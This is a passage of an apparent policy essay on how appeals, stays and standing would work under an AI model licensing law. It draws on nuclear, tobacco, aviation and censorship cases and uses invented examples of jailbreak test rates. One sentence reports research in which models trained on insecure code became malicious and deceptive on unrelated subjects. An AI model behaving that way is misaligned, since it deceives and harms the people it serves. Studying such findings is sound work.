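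The result depends on who has to prove what. If the agency must show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 1%, it needs at least 11 successes in 600 attempts, so Tarn gets its permit. If Tarn must show with the same confidence that the true rate is below 1%, there can be at most one success, so the agency wins. With two to ten successes, the burden of proof decides the case. A committee that simply compared 1.2% with 1% would have chosen a third rule, perhaps without noticing, and that rule carries its own balance between false approvals and false denials.

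The committee should therefore begin by sorting the disputed issues into questions of measurement, law and acceptable risk, and publish the list so that both sides can object to it. For each issue, the adviser can help by asking whether a statute or regulation sets the limit. If one does, the committee applies it. If none does, the committee should report the range of plausible failure rates and send the choice back to the agency, which can adopt a general rule and answer for it politically.

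Giving the lawyer a vote would not help with this problem. Lawyers know more than engineers about burdens of proof, but not about how much danger the public should accept. In the Utah nuclear waste case, the lawyer with the deciding vote had no special skill in judging how large a margin of safety was enough. An AI agency could leave less to such judgments by publishing, along with its 1% limit, the required level of confidence, the minimum number of attempts and which side bears the burden of proof.

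## Who may appeal, and what happens to the model meanwhile

Any appeal body will make mistakes, whether its members are lawyers, specialists or both, and the rules on who may appeal affect which mistakes it makes. In a hypothetical example, developers apply for permits for 100 models, 10 of which are too dangerous to release. The agency wrongly approves 10% of the dangerous models and wrongly refuses 20% of the safe ones. If nobody can appeal, the result is 1 false approval and 18 false denials.

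If only refused developers may appeal and all of them do, the appeal board hears 27 cases, 9 about dangerous models and 18 about safe ones. If the board errs at the same rates as the agency but independently of it, it wrongly approves 10% of the dangerous models, which raises false approvals from 1 to 1.9 on average. It wrongly refuses 20% of the safe ones, so false denials fall from 18 to 3.6.

If opponents also appeal every approval, the board decides all 100 applications. The figures return to 1 and 18, because the board's judgment has replaced the agency's.

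Allowing only applicants to appeal therefore removes 14.4 false denials and adds 0.9 false approvals, a ratio of 16 to 1. Leaving aside their cost, such appeals are worthwhile only if a false approval does less than 16 times as much harm as a false denial. Mowshowitz's objection to giving developers several chances to win is strong if a "dangerous" model is one that could help someone start an epidemic, because that harm could be thousands of times worse than a delayed product. The objection is much weaker if the model only slightly exceeds a cautious limit. The break-even ratio also depends on how many applications are dangerous. It is 176 if 1 in 100 are dangerous, and less than 2 if 50 in 100 are.

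The board's mistakes would probably not be independent of the agency's, since both might use the same tests and hire from the same small group of experts. Suppose the board adopts the agency's view in half of its cases and judges the rest afresh. After applicants' appeals, there would then be 1.45 false approvals and 10.8 false denials. The appeals would still correct 16 false denials for each false approval they add, but they would correct only half as many mistakes at about the same cost.

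The break-even ratio changes if the board follows the agency more on one kind of model than the other. If it copies half of the agency's refusals of safe models, perhaps because it trusts the same faulty test, but judges every dangerous model afresh, the ratio drops to 8. If it copies half of the refusals of dangerous models but judges every safe one afresh, the ratio rises to 32. No board knows in advance which models are safe, but it can get closer to the second pattern by overturning refusals only when it finds a specific error, such as a test that counted the model's refusals as successful attacks, instead of scoring the whole application again.

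### Outsiders to a license

In June 2025, the Supreme Court decided two cases in which the right to sue over a license depended largely on whether the statute used the word "party" or "person".

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) concerned a company that applied in 2018 to store spent nuclear fuel in West Texas. Fasken, a local business that grazes cattle and runs oil and gas wells, asked to join the proceeding. The Commission refused because Fasken had not shown a genuine dispute with the applicant over the law or the facts, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that decision. A Texas state agency commented on a draft environmental study but did not ask to join. After the Commission granted a 40-year license in 2021, the state and Fasken both sued, arguing that the Commission had no power to license private storage away from a reactor.

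They won in the Fifth Circuit but lost in the Supreme Court by six votes to three. Under the statute, only a "party aggrieved" by a licensing order can challenge it. The Court held that the parties are the applicant and anyone the Commission has admitted to the proceeding, so submitting comments is not enough. An outsider may still be able to sue under a very narrow exception, which applies if an agency acts entirely beyond its powers and against a specific prohibition.

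Under an AI law with the same wording, a biosecurity group worried about Tarn's model would have to ask to join before the agency decided. If the agency required a specific objection, as the nuclear regulator does, the group might struggle to write one without seeing confidential test results. It could go to court over its exclusion, but if it lost, it could not challenge the permit.

Requiring outsiders to come forward early is useful because the agency can then answer their objections before it decides. But the rule can leave an important legal question unanswered. The Supreme Court never decided whether the Commission had the power to grant the license, and a company that has just received a license has no reason to challenge that power.

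The U.S. Supreme Court, by contrast, read the right to appeal broadly in *Food and Drug Administration v. R. J. Reynolds Vapor Co.* (2025). The FDA had refused to authorize the company's Vuse Alto e-cigarettes, and the tobacco statute lets "any person adversely affected" by a refusal go to court. The FDA argued that only the manufacturer qualified. The justices held, seven to two, that shops that would have sold the product also qualified, because they lose sales after a refusal and risk prison if they sell it anyway. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting with Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote that Congress had set up a process between the manufacturer and the FDA in which shops had no part.

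The shops mattered mainly because they gave the manufacturer another choice of court. R.J. Reynolds is based in North Carolina, so on its own it could have sued only there or in Washington. By suing together with a Texas shop and a Mississippi trade association, it could file in the Fifth Circuit, which suspended the FDA's refusal. An AI developer with customers in every state could presumably choose its court in the same way, unless the statute sent all cases to one court.

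The phrase "any person adversely affected" would let businesses that built products on Tarn's model contest a refusal. It might also let Tarn's rivals contest an approval. The Court noted that in 1940 it had treated a broadcaster's competitors as "adversely affected" when the government granted the broadcaster a license. A rival would know where to look for weaknesses in Tarn's safety case, but it would profit from any delay, even if its objections were poor.

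Under the tobacco law, only the holder of an approval can challenge the FDA's decision to withdraw it. A shop can therefore sue over the refusal of a product it hopes to sell, but not over the withdrawal of one it has sold for years. The FDA thought Congress could not have meant this, but the Court followed the law's wording. An AI statute should say separately who can challenge a refusal, an approval and a revocation.

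A statute's wording cannot give everyone the right to sue, because the Constitution also requires a plaintiff to have suffered, or to face, a concrete injury. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that doctors who did not prescribe an abortion drug could not challenge looser rules for it. The biosecurity group would have a similar problem even if it were right about the danger, because it would be predicting that some unknown person might misuse Tarn's model against some unknown victim.

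### A public advocate

Unless Congress provides otherwise, competitors are the most likely to challenge an approval. Congress could create a public advocate, an official whose job is to contest approvals that look unsafe. The 2024 model bill gave a similar role to a deputy within the agency.

The statute would have to give the advocate this right expressly. In *R.J. Reynolds*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated an observation from an earlier case that neither it nor any appeals court had ever held that a government agency acting as a regulator was "adversely affected". The statute could follow aviation law, which lets the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) go to court when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) overrules the FAA on a pilot's or airline's certificate, if the ruling would seriously hinder the FAA's work. An AI agency with the same right could challenge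 a board's wrongly granted permits, the source of the extra 0.9 false approvals in the invented example.

An advocate could do more good than that by choosing cases well. In the same example, the agency approves 73 models, one of which is dangerous. Suppose the advocate contests 10 of these approvals, including the dangerous one. The board catches the dangerous model 90% of the time but also wrongly refuses 20% of the nine safe ones.

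| Who appeals (invented figures) | False approvals | False denials |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 18 |
| Refused applicants | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Refused applicants, and opponents of every approval | 1 | 18 |
| Refused applicants, and an advocate whose 10 cases include the dangerous model | 1 | 5.4 |
| Refused applicants, and an advocate who picks 10 cases at random | 1.8 | 5.6 |

With a skilled advocate, appeals eliminate more than two-thirds of false denials and leave false approvals unchanged. An unskilled advocate barely improves safety and wrongly blocks about two more models. The advocate would therefore need the full test files, including the confidential parts, and a few independent testers.

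The advocate's appeals should go to the board before any court. The constitutional requirement that a plaintiff show injury applies to courts but not to agency tribunals, and judges may be reluctant to hear a suit between two parts of the executive branch. After *Slaughter*, the president could probably still dismiss an advocate for contesting an approval the president favored. Congress could make appeals less dependent on the advocate by also letting outside groups appeal to the board if they had raised a specific objection before the agency decided.

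An approval should not take effect until the time for contesting it has run out. Five working days would probably be enough if the advocate had followed the application from the start. The delay is essential if the developer plans to publish the weights, because nobody can recall them, but it is mainly a convenience if the model stays on the developer's own machines, where the developer can switch it off later.

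### Automatic suspension in EU chemicals appeals

A company that appeals to the board of the EU's chemicals agency can postpone any tests the agency has demanded, because the appeal has automatic "suspensive effect" under *Article 91 Decisions subject to appeal* (2007). It can usually keep selling the substance in the meantime.

This protects companies from paying for tests that the board may later find unnecessary. It also spares animals, since nobody can undo an animal test if the agency later loses the appeal.

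*Advancing REACH* (2021), a report from Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, sets out the disadvantages of automatic suspension. Appeals took roughly 12 to 24 months. During that time, a company that appealed had an advantage over competitors that had paid for their tests, and regulators had to wait for evidence that might justify restricting the substance. The report suggested ending automatic suspension and letting the board decide case by case. EU courts already work this way, and they had refused all the requests the report examined to suspend chemical-testing decisions. Of the six EU appeal boards the report compared, three suspend decisions automatically and three, including those for aviation and energy, do so only if the board agrees.

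But the appeals were often justified. Companies had brought 170 by June 2020. They had won 22%, lost 20%, and withdrawn 35%, often after the agency corrected its decision. Most of the rest were still pending. Ending automatic suspension would therefore have forced some companies to obey decisions that turned out to be wrong.

The nearest equivalent in AI is an order to run more safety tests on a model already on sale. These tests use staff and computing time but no animals, and the developer can run them while the model stays available. Automatically suspending the order during an appeal would be hard to justify, because the developer could sell the model for its whole commercial life without ever running the tests.

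### Emergency orders in aviation

In American aviation, if the FAA suspends or revokes a certificate, an appeal to the NTSB normally puts the order on hold, under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*. But if the FAA tells the NTSB that safety requires immediate action, the order takes effect at once, and a pilot must hand over the certificate and stop flying.

The pilot then has 48 hours to ask the NTSB to review whether there is an emergency, and the NTSB must answer within five days of receiving the request. If it finds no emergency, it suspends the FAA's order for the rest of the appeal. According to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*, the hearing on the case itself must finish within 30 days. It typically lasts a day or two, and the judge announces the decision at the end. The losing side has two days to appeal to the full board, which must finish the case within 60 days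 of the pilot's original appeal. The NTSB does not have to accept the FAA's version of the facts. A pilot who needs longer to prepare can give up the fast timetable, but the FAA cannot slow it down.

Congress added the five-day review in 2000. Until then, a pilot or airline could get a final decision within 60 days but could not ask the NTSB to review whether there was an emergency. AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”* lists pilots' unions, airline associations and private flying groups among the supporters of the change, who wanted to "provide due process to certificate holders where now none exists".

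The five-day review is narrow and involves no hearing. Under the rules in the eCFR, the judge must assume that the FAA's factual allegations are true. The judge then considers whether suspending the order would be likely to compromise safety. In *Practice and procedures*, the explanation it published with an earlier version of these rules, the NTSB argued that the review should not be used to contest the underlying facts, because the 60-day process exists for that. The current rules do let both sides submit affidavits and other records about whether the emergency is real.

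This arrangement would suit AI shutdowns better than section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, which gives the Secretary who issued the order 30 days to decide the developer's challenge. If the aviation timetable had applied to the Fable 5 order of June 12, an independent ruling on the emergency would have come by June 19, eleven days before Commerce withdrew the order.

But a developer might well lose that ruling. If a judge has to assume that a jailbreak lets ordinary users build cyber weapons, the emergency is nearly proved. An AI version should allow one quick technical check within the five days, such as comparing the suspended model with a competitor's, as specialists could have done with Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Automated tests could often give a rough answer in that time.

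### Suspending a refusal and suspending a shutdown

Suspending a shutdown puts a model back on the market, but suspending or canceling a refusal still leaves the developer without a license. To release its model, Tarn would need the court to grant a temporary license, and judges are much less willing to give a developer new permission than to preserve what it already had.

R.J. Reynolds was in a more favorable position because its e-cigarettes were already in shops. The FDA had promised not to enforce the law while manufacturers applied for authorization, so suspending a refusal could help keep the products on sale. Many AI models would be in the same position under the first licensing law, since they would already have users when it took effect. Congress should decide in the statute whether those models can stay available during an appeal, or courts will have to decide in dozens of cases.

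A board should base what it allows during an appeal on what it can later reverse. It could let a developer that was refused a license offer a hosted model to a small group of vetted customers, and end that access if the appeal failed. It should not allow publication of the weights, because the agency could not undo publication even if it won the appeal. A developer can pause a training run by saving the partly trained model and resume later, losing mainly time and the use of expensive machines. The board should automatically suspend any order to delete weights and require secure storage instead, because deletion could destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

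### The American test for a stay

If the statute provides no special rule, a developer must ask a court for a stay. The Supreme Court restated the usual test in *Nken v. Holder* (2009), an immigration case. A judge considers whether the applicant has made a strong showing that they will probably win, whether they will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would seriously harm anyone else, and where the public interest lies. The first two factors matter most. When the government is the opponent, the last two merge because courts treat the government's interest as the public's.

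A developer would find this test hard to meet. Courts defer to agencies on technical findings, so Tarn would struggle to show early on that it would probably win a dispute over its 3% failure rate. Lost sales do not normally count as irreparable harm, because a court can award money later. Tarn could answer that companies usually cannot recover such losses from the federal government and that its model will soon be out of date, but judges have not treated these arguments consistently. On the public interest, the agency would cite the risk of a catastrophe, and few judges would want to be responsible for ignoring it.

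A developer's best chance is a purely legal argument. In February 1979, the Federal Railroad Administration issued an emergency order against the Louisville and Nashville Railroad because of its safety record with hazardous cargo. The order treated all 10,600 miles of the company's track as a single facility and limited trains carrying such cargo to 30 miles an hour. A trial judge ruled that the statute did not allow this and blocked the order. According to OpenJurist's *Louisville and Nashville Railroad Company v. M Sullivan*, the government asked for the order to apply during its appeal, and the appeals court refused. The order went beyond the agency's powers even though the cargo was dangerous. Tarn's argument that making artificial text is not "training" is also purely legal, and a judge could assess it in days without studying the transcripts.

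### Appeal times and release times

Of these periods, only the five-day emergency review is short compared with the time developers take to replace their models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.6 the following June, or about one numbered version every two months. At that pace, an appeal as long as those in EU chemicals cases would last through six to twelve versions. The 60 days for a full aviation appeal would be about the time between two versions, and the 45-day limit on a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would be most of that time.

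A refused developer will therefore often do better to retrain the model and apply again than to appeal. An appeal may still help later versions. If Tarn establishes that vague answers do not count as successful attacks, its next model will benefit even if Tarn has already abandoned the first. The board should be able to finish such a case after the model is obsolete if the same test will apply to its successor.

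Short deadlines also burden an agency that has only a few testers. A five-day deadline in one case takes them away from other applications, and developers could time their appeals to exploit this. Strict deadlines should probably apply only to shutdowns, where a model's users are already waiting, and to a limited number of disputed points in appeals against refusals.

### *Freedman v. Maryland*

The Constitution might impose deadlines of its own if releasing a model counts as speech. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed the film *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theater without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that the censors would have licensed the film, but its courts convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction.

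The Court accepted that a state could require people to submit films in advance, but only with three safeguards. The censor must prove that the law does not protect the film. Within a short period fixed by law, the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it, and any ban before the court rules must be as brief as possible. The court must then give a prompt final decision.

Maryland's system had none of these. The censors had no deadline, and a theater owner who disagreed with them had to sue. In the only reported case with dates, the first court took four months and the film was cleared on appeal after six. The appeals court had overturned the censors in every reported case, but an owner with a small stake in one film might never get that far. The justices also thought censors may be less sensitive to free speech than a court, because their job is to censor.

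The Court set no exact time limit, but it pointed to a New York procedure against obscene books that required a hearing within one day of both sides stating their positions and a ruling within two days after the hearing. In 1968, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Teitel Film v. Cusack* that Chicago's process was too slow because it took 50 to 57 days before the city even went to court. The 2024 model bill gave its panels 60 days for the first decision alone.

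*Freedman* also suggested letting theaters submit films early enough to settle any dispute before opening night. Developers could likewise submit a model while still preparing its launch. This works less well for AI than for films, because developers often keep changing a model until shortly before its release, and the agency would have to check whether the changes affected its results.

The case also lets more people challenge a license requirement. Freedman had never applied for a license, but the Court let him challenge the whole system as a defense to the criminal charge. An AI developer could try the same defense after releasing a model without a permit, but would risk prison on an unsettled question of law.

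### Whether releasing a model is speech

The Supreme Court has never decided whether software, or a language model's output, is speech. The closest precedent is probably *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about Daniel Bernstein, an academic who needed a government license to publish an encryption program. Lower courts agreed that the program's source code was protected, because programmers read source code to exchange ideas. The Ninth Circuit did not extend this to object code, which instructs a machine, and its decision never became binding.

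Mark and Scher think weights are more like object code. Nobody reads or discusses a trillion parameters one by one, and their purpose is to make a computer work. Courts have also upheld rules on software because of what it does, letting the government require registration from sellers of stock-trading programs, punish the illegal export of nuclear simulation software, and restrict computer files for making untraceable guns. On this view, licensing a model because it can help make a biological weapon regulates a dangerous tool.

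A developer would reply that a model's main function is to produce language, so nobody can restrict the function without restricting speech. The Constitution also protects readers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing to deliver communist propaganda from abroad, even though the foreign writers had no First Amendment rights. Chatbot users could claim a right to read a model's answers, whether or not the model counts as a speaker. According to the Harvard Law Review, export rules already exempt widely distributed software, partly to protect free access to information. A developer that wanted to publish weights could rely on the same principle.

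Safety tests could also affect more speech than an agency intends. Mark and Scher cite research in which training models to write insecure code made them malicious and deceptive on unrelated subjects. Retraining a model to pass a biological-weapons test might likewise change how it discusses medicine or politics. Mark and Scher suggest that better understanding of training could reduce such side effects. They distinguish such a test from the political censorship in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which avoids questions about the Tiananmen Square protests.

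The developer's argument seems weakest for licenses to train a model or hold its weights, since neither activity by itself communicates anything. It is stronger for API access, where a refusal prevents people from reading text they have asked for. Publishing weights falls between the two, because people can't read the file itself but can download it and use it to produce text.

Even if a court found that a release was speech, *Freedman* might not apply in full. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), a case about licensing sexually oriented businesses, the leading opinion required a quick decision and prompt access to a court but did not make the city go to court or prove its case there. It reasoned that the city was checking applicants' general qualifications rather than judging the content of particular works. Mark and Scher add that a licensing system needs no special safeguards if it ignores content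 and regulates only the time, place and manner of speech. An AI agency that reads a model's answers for biological advice is judging content, so it would be closer to Maryland's censors than to the officials in Dallas.

Congress could meet most of *Freedman*'s requirements without waiting for an answer, because developers need quick decisions anyway. Putting the burden of proof on the agency would be harder to accept, because Tarn could then get its permit despite the seven successes in 600 attempts. *Freedman* also requires a court to make the final decision on whether to ban a work. If *Freedman* applied in full, Congress could not leave that decision to an expert panel and let judges check only the procedure.
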